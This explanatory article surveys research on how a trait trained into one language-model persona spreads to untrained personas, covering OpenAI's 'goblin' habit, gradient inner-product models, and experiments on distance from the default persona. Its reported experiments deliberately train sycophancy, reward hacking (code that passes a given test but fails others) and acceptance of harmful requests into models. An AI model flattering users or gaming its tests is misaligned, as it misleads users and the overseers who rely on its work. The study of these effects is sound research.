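# Predicting which untrained personas inherit a behaviour trained into another persona

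## What it means for one persona to inherit another's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The same network can answer as different characters or roles, called personas, such as a patient tutor, a pirate or a plain assistant, depending on the text it is given. All of a model's personas share one set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so training one persona to have a trait, such as a habit of flattery, can also give that trait to untrained personas. Which personas pick up the trait, and how strongly, is an open question. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

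OpenAI encountered this question while investigating its models' use of the word "goblin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in November 2025 users complained that the new model GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company searched for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked for the word to be included in the search. The search showed that, once GPT-5.1 was out, ChatGPT wrote "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often.

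Mentions of these creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The Nerdy prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

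The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many responses, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had designed one reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favoured responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same problem without either word.

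That explains goblins under the Nerdy prompt. But the habit also appeared without the prompt, although OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI found that, over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. A habit can grow this way and still be heavily concentrated in one persona. Suppose, hypothetically, that mentions climbed from 1% to 10% of responses under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates would have risen tenfold, but the first would have gained 9 percentage points and the second only 0.09.

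OpenAI also describes a loop that could spread the tic further. Some rewarded responses contained the tic, the model then produced it more often, and some of that output was used as example answers in later training. GPT-5.5's training data contained many mentions of goblins, and GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the line begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". This instruction changes the model's behaviour only in Codex and leaves its weights unchanged.

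The case is good evidence that rewarding one persona can change others, but it gives no rule for predicting which ones. Comparing samples with and without the Nerdy prompt pools all the other personas, so one that picked up the habit strongly is averaged with one that didn't pick it up. The case also mixes two routes by which the habit could spread, shared weights and reused outputs, and OpenAI's fix (removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data) addressed both at once. The 66.7% figure also partly reflects who picks a nerdy personality and what they ask it. Finding out which personas inherit a trait requires training a chosen trait into one chosen persona and then measuring each of the others separately.

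### How researchers train a trait into a persona

Developers first train a network to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that this enables the network to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to play one character, a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise describe post-training as eliciting and refining one of the many characters a network has already learned to simulate. The assistant is the default persona, which users get unless a system prompt specifies another. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to it.

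Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of material. Much of the evidence on inheritance comes from supervised fine-tuning. The researcher supplies prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. To train sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) into a tutor persona, the researcher puts the tutor's system prompt before every example and writes flattering answers. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of example answers, so it can produce a trait that nobody intended.

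Many researchers save computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have about 262,000. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rank-32 adapter for every combination of trait and system prompt, so each run began from the same untouched model. Once in place, though, an adapter is active for every prompt, including the pirate prompt, regardless of which prompt it was trained under.

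A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, differ with every input. Lu and colleagues had a model play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and averaged its activations over its responses in each role to get a vector (a list of numbers) for that role. Some proposed predictors of inheritance compare such vectors.

Researchers also need to measure the trait itself. A script can search for the word "goblin", but identifying flattery or dangerous advice takes judgement, so researchers usually use a second language model, called the judge. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model label each response as showing the trait, not showing it, or degenerate (incoherent or severely repetitive). They excluded any evaluation in which 25% or more of the responses were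 degenerate. Heavy fine-tuning can make a model produce gibberish, which a judge with only two labels might count as not showing the trait. The trait's rate is the share of responses that show it.

### Inheritance and its matrix

Call the persona under which the training happens the source persona, and any untrained persona under which researchers then measure the trait a target persona. Inheritance is the rise in the trait's rate under the target persona that training under the source persona causes:

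inheritance (source → target) = target's rate after training − target's rate before training

Comparing personas only by their rates after training can be misleading, because their rates before training may differ. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt in place. The default persona's acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. Under a "malicious" prompt that orders the model always to accept, the rate rose from 76.1% to 100%, and under a "safety" prompt that orders it to refuse harmful requests, it rose from 0% to 26.2%. The malicious persona's final rate was almost four times the safe persona's, but the two rises were similar, at 23.9 and 26.2 percentage points.

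Comparing rises in percentage points does not settle the matter either, because the malicious persona had only 23.9 points left to gain. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026), which studies traits rather than personas, divides each rise by the maximum rise possible from the starting rate. On that scale the malicious persona scores 1 and the safe one 0.262, which reverses the order again. Both scales are valid, but percentage points measure how many more bad responses users will see, while the rescaled score measures how much of the remaining good behaviour the training removed. A prediction about inheritance therefore has to specify its scale, and a ranking that holds on only one scale deserves some suspicion.

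Repeating the measurement for every source and target gives an inheritance matrix. Each row is a source persona, each column is a target persona, and each cell holds the rise for that pair. The diagonal shows what each source persona itself learned. The matrix need not be symmetric, since the tutor may inherit a lot from the pirate even if the pirate inherits little from the tutor. Zhao and colleagues built matrices like this with raw rates instead of rises, including one for a laboratory version of the goblin habit. Each row requires a training run. Their 15 system prompts, four traits and two models took 120 fine-tuning runs, so a prediction made before training would be useful.

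### Three questions about one row

In an invented example, a lab trains sycophancy into a tutor persona, and sycophancy then rises by 40 percentage points under the default persona, 30 under a nurse persona and 5 under a pirate persona. One can ask how far the trait spread on average (the row mean, 25 points), which personas inherited it (the order of the cells within the row), or what the calibrated rate is for each persona. If the nurse flattered in 10% of responses before training, a good forecast of the rate after training is near 40%. Here are three imaginary predictors of that row, in percentage points.

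| | Default | Nurse | Pirate | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rise | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Predictor A | 5 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Predictor B | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Predictor C | 37 | 32 | 6 | 25 |

Predictor A gets the average exactly right but ranks the personas in reverse order. Predictor B ranks them correctly but predicts only a fifth of the actual spread. Only Predictor C would work both for deciding which personas to test first and for checking a rule that no persona may flatter in more than 20% of responses. B would still help with the first, but it would badly mislead a lab on the second, because it predicts 16% for the nurse when the true rate is 40%.

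The pirate's 5 points could also be sampling noise. The smallest test set that Mukherjee and colleagues used has 85 prompts. With one response per prompt, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Both errors are smaller when the rates are close to zero. Ranking weak inheritors correctly takes far more samples than detecting a change in the default persona.

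Three studies from the autumn of 2026 address questions close to these, though not all the same one. Zhao and colleagues predict narrowness, the gap between the trait's rate under the source persona and its average elsewhere, which is close to predicting the row mean. They warn that their predictor ranks training prompts but doesn't give a calibrated estimate of spread. Even a strong correlation with narrowness doesn't test whether the predictor gets the order within a row right. Liu and colleagues predict individual cells, for traits, and score a predictor by how well it ranks the pairs from all rows pooled together. A predictor can therefore get some of its score from differences between rows rather than from the order within them.

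The calibrated rate is where Mukherjee and colleagues have the most to offer. They trained models to give bad advice on one topic and measured bad advice on another, over many training settings and five models. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100% (the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve), the two rates fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ a + b·Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

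For each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison, which covers both unsafe advice and sycophancy, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variance when fitted to all the models together. Once the line has been fitted for a pair, a single measurement on the trained topic gives an estimate for the other. This measurement comes from a model that has already been trained, so it saves testing the second topic but cannot be used to predict the outcome of a training run in advance.

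### Other kinds of spread, and two meanings of "persona"

That result concerns spread across topics. The model that gives reckless medical advice and then reckless do-it-yourself advice is playing the same character, and only the subject changes. Spread across traits, where training one trait changes others, is a different case. Liu and colleagues studied it using a list of 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. They trained models on 49 of these values, each on a single value, and measured the effects across all 66. A trait can also pass from one model to another, as when a new model is trained on text that an older one wrote.

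Evidence about one kind of spread is only weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could flatter users on every topic when playing a tutor but never when playing a pirate. Studies would then correctly report near-total spread across topics and almost none across personas.

This is easy to miss because papers use "persona" for both characters and traits. Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use it for a character, such as an oracle or a secretary. Mukherjee and colleagues define it as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short phrase can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", so the question in their title is about topics, not characters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) includes evil, sycophancy and hallucination in a table of personas, but also "loser", someone who lacks confidence and gives up easily, which is partly a character. Prompts can combine the two as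 well. The Nerdy prompt set up a mentor largely by listing the traits the mentor should have.

The term "persona vector" is ambiguous in the same way. Liu and colleagues use it for the difference in average activation between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, which is better described as a trait vector. If "persona" means a character, a persona vector is the model's average activation under that character's prompt. Similar persona vectors for a tutor and a nurse might suggest that the nurse will inherit the tutor's habits. If the trait vectors for flattery and dishonesty are similar, that might suggest that training flattery will also produce dishonesty, but it doesn't show which characters will have either trait.

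## Why training one persona changes the others

A training step under the tutor's prompt changes the same weights that produce the pirate's responses. This may or may not change the pirate's behaviour, because a weight change can have a large effect under one prompt and almost none under another.

Getting from shared weights to a prediction about inheritance takes three further premises:

- Training changes the weights so little that the effect on each persona is close to linear.
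- Each step follows the gradient of the source persona's objective, as in plain gradient descent.
- Personas whose gradients align with the source's at the start of training stay aligned with it until the end.

If all three hold, a short formula gives the size of the effect on every persona. In practice each of them holds only partly.

### The effect of one training step

If a response shows the trait with probability P, the log-odds of the trait are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so they stretch out differences between rates near 0% or near 100%, as the probit scale also does in the experiments on topics.

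Write s for the trait's log-odds under the source persona, t for its log-odds under the target persona, and θ for the full list of weights. The gradient ∇s has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which s rises as that weight rises. A step of plain gradient training adds η∇s to the weights, where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The change in the target's log-odds is then

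t(θ + η∇s) − t(θ) ≈ ∇t · (η∇s) = η (∇t · ∇s)

The approximation treats t as linear over the step. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and sums the results. A weight adds to the total if raising it changes the trait in the same direction under both personas, and subtracts from it if the directions are opposite.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a fuller version of the formula for classifiers and shows that the neglected part is of order η². Halving the learning rate therefore halves the main effect but cuts the error to about a quarter. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extended the analysis to language models, where whole responses complicate it because each contains many tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies how training on one prompt changes a model's answer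 to another, applies the formula only to the answer's first token. Flattery is a property of the whole response, so practical gradient estimators must approximate its gradient from samples.

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the example answers, which raises s only indirectly. In the simplest case, where training raises ln P under the source persona, the gradient is (1 − P)∇s and the effect on the target becomes η(1 − P)(∇t · ∇s). The extra factor, 1 − P, is 0.5 when the source persona shows the trait half the time and 0.01 when it shows it 99% of the time, so further training on the trait has little effect on any persona once the source has learned it.

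Ren demonstrated the one-step effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training the network on one image of a 4 made it more likely to classify a 9, which looks similar, as a 4, and barely changed its output for a 0.

The same mathematics explains why similar inputs tend to have aligned gradients. For one weight matrix and one token under each persona, the inner product of the gradients is the product of two numbers. The first compares the activations entering the matrix under the two personas, and the second compares how strongly each of the matrix's outputs affects the trait under each persona. Even when the activations are similar, the inner product of the gradients is near zero if the outputs affect the trait in unrelated ways, because the second number is then near zero.

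### A toy model with four personas

Suppose a model has only three weights, w, and the trait's log-odds under a persona are w · f(persona), where f(persona) is a fixed list of three features. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to w is f(persona), so comparing two personas' gradients means comparing their features. We train the model under persona A.

| Persona | Features f | Inner product with A | Cosine with A |
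|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | (0.5, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.22 |
| D | (4, 0, 4) | 8 | 0.63 |

All four personas use the first coordinate, so they share the first weight. Only A uses the second coordinate, so changes to the second weight affect only A. B, C and D use the third coordinate but A does not, so training A never changes the third weight.

Training A moves the log-odds of A, B, C and D in the proportion 5 : 4 : 1 : 8. D moves further than A because it depends on the shared weight twice as strongly. The inner product of the gradients correctly predicts these changes in this model. The cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, wrongly ranks B above D because it measures only how closely the gradients' directions match and ignores how strongly the target responds.

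The inner product is the same in both directions, so an equally scaled step under D would move A by 8 too. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry of this kind, up to terms of order η². The inheritance matrix can still be asymmetric, because researchers usually train until the source persona has learned the trait, and some personas learn it in fewer steps than others. Training A until its own log-odds have risen by 5 raises D's by 8, but training D until its own have risen by 5 raises A's by only 1.25, because D's inner product with itself is 32. Ranking personas within a row requires only the inner products, but comparing rows also requires knowing how fast each source learns.

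### How well the premises hold

Unlike a neural network, the toy model is exactly linear. A single training step may be tiny, but a whole training run is not, since taking a trait from 1% to 99% shifts its log-odds by about 9.2.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked whether a linear approximation around the starting weights could reproduce the improvement, and whether the inner products between gradients stayed roughly fixed. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed, though the bar for linearity was fairly low because the approximation only had to recover half of the improvement. The tasks that failed tended to have awkward prompts, such as a bare colon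 where the model had to name the type of a question. Malladi and colleagues argue that a model changes little when the new task resembles something it can already do. If that carries over to traits, the formula should work better for a habit the model already shows occasionally than for one it has to learn from scratch.

Newer measurements on larger models are encouraging. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports linear-approximation errors between about 0.0007 and 0.018 for four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But these errors come from a sentiment task and a coin-flip task, which are very different from training a personality trait.

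A fine-tuned model doesn't automatically stay close to its linear approximation, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) points out. The paper adds a penalty for moving away from the starting weights and proves a limit on the gap between the model and its approximation. Without the penalty, the paper's limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time, but the penalty makes it level off. Too strong a penalty can stop the model from learning the task well. The formula is therefore best justified for short runs that change the weights little, but many persona experiments train until the source shows the trait nearly every time.

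The premise about alignment allows gradients to change a lot during training, as long as their relative alignment does not. If B's inner product with the source stays four times C's, B ends up with four times C's shift, even if both inner products shrink. Ren found roughly this pattern with the digits. After a messy first 30 or so passes through the data, the strength of the influences still changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, Ren and Sutherland found the same rough stability in language model fine-tuning.

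In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) trained one network to recognise nine attributes of faces and tracked how a training step on one attribute affected the others. The attribute that helped another most could change partway through training. This is a problem for predicting effects before training, when the only gradients available are those at the starting weights.

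The remaining premise, that training uses plain gradient descent, is usually false. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The effect on the target is then about η ∇t · sign(∇s).

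In the toy model, the sign of A's gradient is (1, 1, 0), so A, B, C and D move in the proportion 3 : 2 : 0.5 : 4. The order is unchanged, but B gets two-thirds of A's shift instead of four-fifths. The order can also change if we add a persona E with features (0, 3, 0), which shares A's second coordinate. Plain gradient descent moves E less than B (3 against 4), while the sign rule moves it more (3 against 2), because the weight E relies on takes as large a step as the one A and B share. A predictor that uses plain inner products can therefore rank personas wrongly even with perfect gradients.

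LoRA seems to distort the inner products between gradients less. Malladi and colleagues prove that, for plain gradient descent in the near-linear case, a LoRA adapter of high enough rank approximately preserves them. This is because the adapter's gradient at the start of training is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections roughly preserve inner products.

### Shared weights without inheritance

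The inner product can also be zero or negative. In the original toy model, a persona with features (0, 0, 2) has an inner product of zero with A and inherits nothing, although it uses the same three weights. A persona with features (−1, 0, 2) has an inner product of −2 with A, so training the trait into A makes the trait rarer in that persona. A hypothetical example is a contrarian character whose prompt turns the model's usual tendency to agree into a tendency to object.

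Unrelated gradients should also have a cosine close to zero. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is around 1/√n in size, or about 0.002 for the rank-32 adapter in the previous section, which has 262,000 entries. So sharing weights makes inheritance possible, but a large effect needs gradients far better aligned than chance.

Both outcomes occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit into Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts. The habit spread broadly to other prompts when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly within the training prompt when trained under some others. Negative effects occur in multitask learning, where task affinity scores fall below zero if a training step on one task makes another worse. This evidence is about tasks rather than personas, but the mechanism is the same.

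### The same shift from different starting rates

The formula predicts changes in log-odds, but users see rates. Two personas can therefore have the same change in log-odds and appear to inherit very different amounts of the behaviour, because they started at different rates. For example, a rise of 2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 7.4. This raises a rate of 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points, but raises a rate of 1% only to 7%, a gain of 6 points.

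Starting rates can even reverse a ranking. Give the toy model starting weights of (−1, −1, −1) and train A until its log-odds have risen by 4:

| Persona | Rate before | Rise in log-odds | Rate after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7% | 4.0 | 73.1% | 68.4 |
| B | 4.7% | 3.2 | 55.0% | 50.2 |
| C | 7.6% | 0.8 | 15.4% | 7.9 |
| D | 0.03% | 6.4 | 16.8% | 16.8 |

D's rise is twice B's in log-odds but only a third of B's in percentage points, because D's starting rate was so low. The order in percentage points is B, D, C, which happens to match the cosine's order. Researchers who scored predictors only in percentage points would conclude that the cosine predicted better than the inner product, even though the inner product predicted the log-odds changes exactly and the order differed only because of the starting rates.

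The goblin case also looks different in log-odds, because training shifted the model about equally with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that goblin mentions grew by almost the same proportion in both conditions, and when a trait is rare, equal relative increases are nearly equal shifts in log-odds.

Real personas do start from different rates of a behaviour. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 open models (0.6 to 20 billion parameters) descriptions of 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated each persona's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. It then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. A keyword-matching script scored each response as 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

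In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but in GPT-OSS 20B it was −0.48. In the same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the generic assistant. These are some of the average scores, as percentages:

| Model | Generic assistant | Average of 275 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% |
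| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 100% | 100% |

Shah and colleagues didn't train any models, so their results only describe how personas behave before training. But the personas' starting rates differ enough to distort a later measurement of inheritance. Suppose training raised the log-odds of sycophancy by 2 under every persona of Llama 3.1 8B. The generic assistant would go from 36% to 81%, and a persona that started at 5% would go to 28%. The assistant would seem to have inherited about twice as much (45 points against 23), even though the change in log-odds was the same. In Qwen 3 0.6B, no persona could show any rise.

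This arithmetic assumes that every prompt starts at the persona's average rate, which is unlikely. A persona that flatters half the time may have a 50% chance of flattering on every prompt, or it may nearly always flatter on half the prompts and almost never on the rest. In the first case, a rise of 2 in log-odds takes the rate from 50% to 88%. In the second, if half the prompts start at 0.1% and the other half at 99.9%, the same rise takes the average only from 50% to 50.4%. Converting a predicted shift into a rate therefore requires the starting rate for each prompt.

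A measured rate of 0% causes a further problem, because its log-odds are minus infinity. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests, the default persona and the safe one both measured 0% before training, but afterwards the safe one was at 26.2%, far below the default. The safety prompt may have weakened the effect of training, or it may have made the true starting rate much lower than the default's, a difference the test set was too small to detect. A rise to 26.2% is a shift of 5.9 in log-odds if the true starting rate was 0.1%, but 10.5 if it was 0.001%.

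The closest evidence on how much starting points matter in real training comes from test questions rather than personas. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, which made them misbehave on unrelated questions too. They compared each question's harmlessness score after this training with its score in the original pre-trained model. The correlation averaged about 0.3, both on 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 questions about harmful topics, so the starting scores accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. The correlation may be weaker because the models they fine-tuned had already been post-trained, so the pre-trained scores came from an earlier starting point. But Zhang and colleagues note that if starting points fully determined the scores, training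 the same model on different narrow datasets would produce nearly the same score on each question, and it didn't.

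## Closeness to the default persona

In the toy model, a trait spread from A to other personas through the one weight they all used. Zhao and colleagues propose that language models have a similar shared part, the default persona. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, the default persona influences responses under every system prompt, and a prompt that asks for an angel or a merchant adds a local persona on top. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the default persona itself, so the trait appears under many other prompts. If the prompt evokes a distant character instead, training mostly changes the local persona, and the trait stays there.

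Using closeness to the default persona for prediction requires locating that persona inside the model, which Lu and colleagues did in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They compared their vectors for hundreds of roles to find the directions along which the roles differ most. The leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and roles fell in much the same order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine. Roles therefore differ inside these models mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, which makes distance from the assistant an obvious candidate predictor.

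### Predicting narrowness from distance

Zhao and colleagues summarise each training run by its narrowness:

narrowness(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(o; s) over the other prompts o

B(o; s) is how often the model shows the trait under prompt o after training under prompt s. The average excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the trait. Low narrowness means the trait spread widely only if the source persona learned it, because narrowness would also be near zero if the model had learned nothing.

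Their predictor is the distance between two persona vectors, measured before any fine-tuning. For each system prompt s, they ran the model on 10,000 texts from the web and averaged its activations at the last input token, just before the response begins. This gives a vector μ(s) for each layer. The distance from the default is

d(s) = average over the middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

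The default persona here is the model with no added system message. The middle layers are 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The 120 training runs covered four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of solving it). The sycophancy data had 1,000 examples in which a user correctly works out a greatest common divisor and the model praises the answer. In the test, the user's answer was wrong, and a response counted as sycophantic if it confirmed that answer.

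Training tended to be narrower, meaning the trait spread less widely, under prompts further from the default. The Pearson correlation between distance and narrowness, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, averaged 0.72 over the four behaviours for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, averaged 0.60 and 0.47. For roughly normal data, these Spearman values mean that in a random pair of prompts, the one closer to the default will spread the trait more widely about 71% of the time for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Distance is useful because measuring it needs no training runs, but it puts many pairs in the wrong order.

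A prompt's distance from the default persona also doesn't predict differences between traits, because it is the same whatever the model learns under that prompt. In one of the paper's later experiments, the same three training prompts gave an average narrowness of 63 points for goblins, 51 for reward hacking and 21 for sycophancy. This is a good reason to limit Zhao and colleagues' claim to relative rankings, as they do.

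### How far to trust the correlation

Each behaviour has only fifteen training prompts, so a Spearman correlation of 0.60 for a single behaviour has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.85. Averaging over four behaviours reduces this uncertainty less than four independent sets of prompts would, because nearly the same prompts, with the same distances, appear in all four. A prompt that is unusual for some unrelated reason can affect every correlation.

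The paper lists 16 prompts, of which 12 describe a character or role (counting "You are a helpful assistant") and one is random text in several languages. The other three each ask for one of the trained behaviours: reasoning briefly, behaving as if the user's solution were correct, and writing code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs. Because the model already shows the trait under such a prompt, training has little left to change (the factor 1 − P in the previous section), which can keep the trait narrow regardless of the prompt's distance from the default. If such prompts also lie far from the default, they inflate the correlation.

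Perhaps the model simply ties a trait to whatever is distinctive about the training prompt, whether or not it describes a character. Another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments is evidence against this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under four unusual system prompts, then asked it general questions under the training prompt and five others. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

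| Training prompt | Under that prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alchemical homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |

A session number is about as easy to recognise as a homunculus, but training under the number barely confined the behaviour to it. This fits the Persona Hierarchy Model if the model stays in its default persona when given the number. The evidence comes from only one model and one kind of training data.

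How strongly the source persona learned the trait could also distort narrowness. Suppose rates across personas follow a straight line on the probit scale, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for rates across topics, with an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.7 (invented values):

| Rate under the source | Rate elsewhere | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6 |
| 60% | 37% | 23 |
| 90% | 65% | 25 |
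| 99% | 87% | 12 |

Narrowness quadruples and then halves, even though the source's relation to the other personas is the same in every row. Two prompts could therefore differ in narrowness simply because the model learned the trait faster under one of them.

For goblins, at least, this can't be the main explanation. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. In a separate experiment in the same paper, training under three other prompts gave average rates of 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. The two experiments may not have used the same test prompts, but the rates under the training prompts are similar, while the rates under other prompts differ about a hundredfold.

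### Which tokens carry the trait

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the shared and local parts in the model's activations. A chat model's input consists of the system prompt, then the user's message, then a few tokens that open the assistant's turn and are the same under every system prompt. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activations at chosen tokens, one layer at a time, with those of the model before fine-tuning. If this makes the trait rarer, the replaced activations were helping to produce it.

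Patching had its largest effects in the middle layers. In models that had learned to mention goblins only under their training prompt, restoring the old activations at the system prompt removed much of the habit, and restoring them at the closing tokens did little. The model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" showed the reverse. For reward hacking, patching the closing tokens mattered more than patching the system prompt in most models. In the helpful-assistant model, patching the closing tokens at layer 16 alone cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Across both behaviours, the narrower the trait, the more it depended on the system prompt and the less on the closing tokens.

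Zhao and colleagues suggest that the closing tokens may carry the default persona's influence, while the system prompt's tokens carry the local persona's. The results fit this, but they would probably look similar without any default persona. A trait that appears under many prompts can hardly depend on the wording of one of them, so it has to depend on something they share, most obviously the closing tokens. The activations at those tokens also draw on all the earlier text, including the system prompt. The patching shows where broad and narrow traits differ, but it doesn't show that the shared part is the assistant character.

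### Moving a persona towards the default

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the distance, because correlations can't show that distance causes narrowness. They first trained a behaviour with no system prompt (Stage 1), then trained the same or another behaviour under one of three system prompts (Stage 2). Stage 1 reduced the narrowness of Stage 2 in every combination. When the Stage 1 behaviour was goblins, Stage 1 also moved the Stage 2 personas closer to the default.

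The largest reductions came when both stages taught the same behaviour. Narrowness for goblins fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because models already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of responses under prompts other than the Stage 2 one after Stage 1 alone. Stage 2 raised this to 68.0%, a rise of about 0.9 in log-odds. The same rise would take a persona from 0.16% to 0.4%, the rate that Stage 2 produced without Stage 1. So Stage 2 may have shifted the other personas about equally in both cases. But the source persona needed a much larger shift when it started from near zero, so the behaviour still spread more after Stage 1, relative to the shift in the source persona.

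Using a different behaviour in each stage avoids most of this problem. Training the goblin behaviour in Stage 1 cut the narrowness of sycophancy in Stage 2 from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though goblin examples don't teach a model to confirm wrong arithmetic.

In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues used Stage 1 to pull a persona towards the default without teaching a trait. Under that persona's prompt, they trained the model to reproduce the responses it would give to 8,000 web texts with no system prompt. They then trained a trait under the same prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of three prompts and three traits. For comparison, they also aligned the playful mentor (OpenAI's Nerdy character) with other personas, and in one control they aligned two personas unrelated to the mentor.

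| Stage 1 | Mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor → default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor → amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor → angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor → competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo → amnesiac (control) | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

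The last three columns give the narrowness of the trait trained under the mentor's prompt in Stage 2. After the mentor was aligned with the default, reward hacking was as common under other prompts as under the mentor's own. Aligning the mentor with other characters moved it part of the way toward the default and had intermediate effects.

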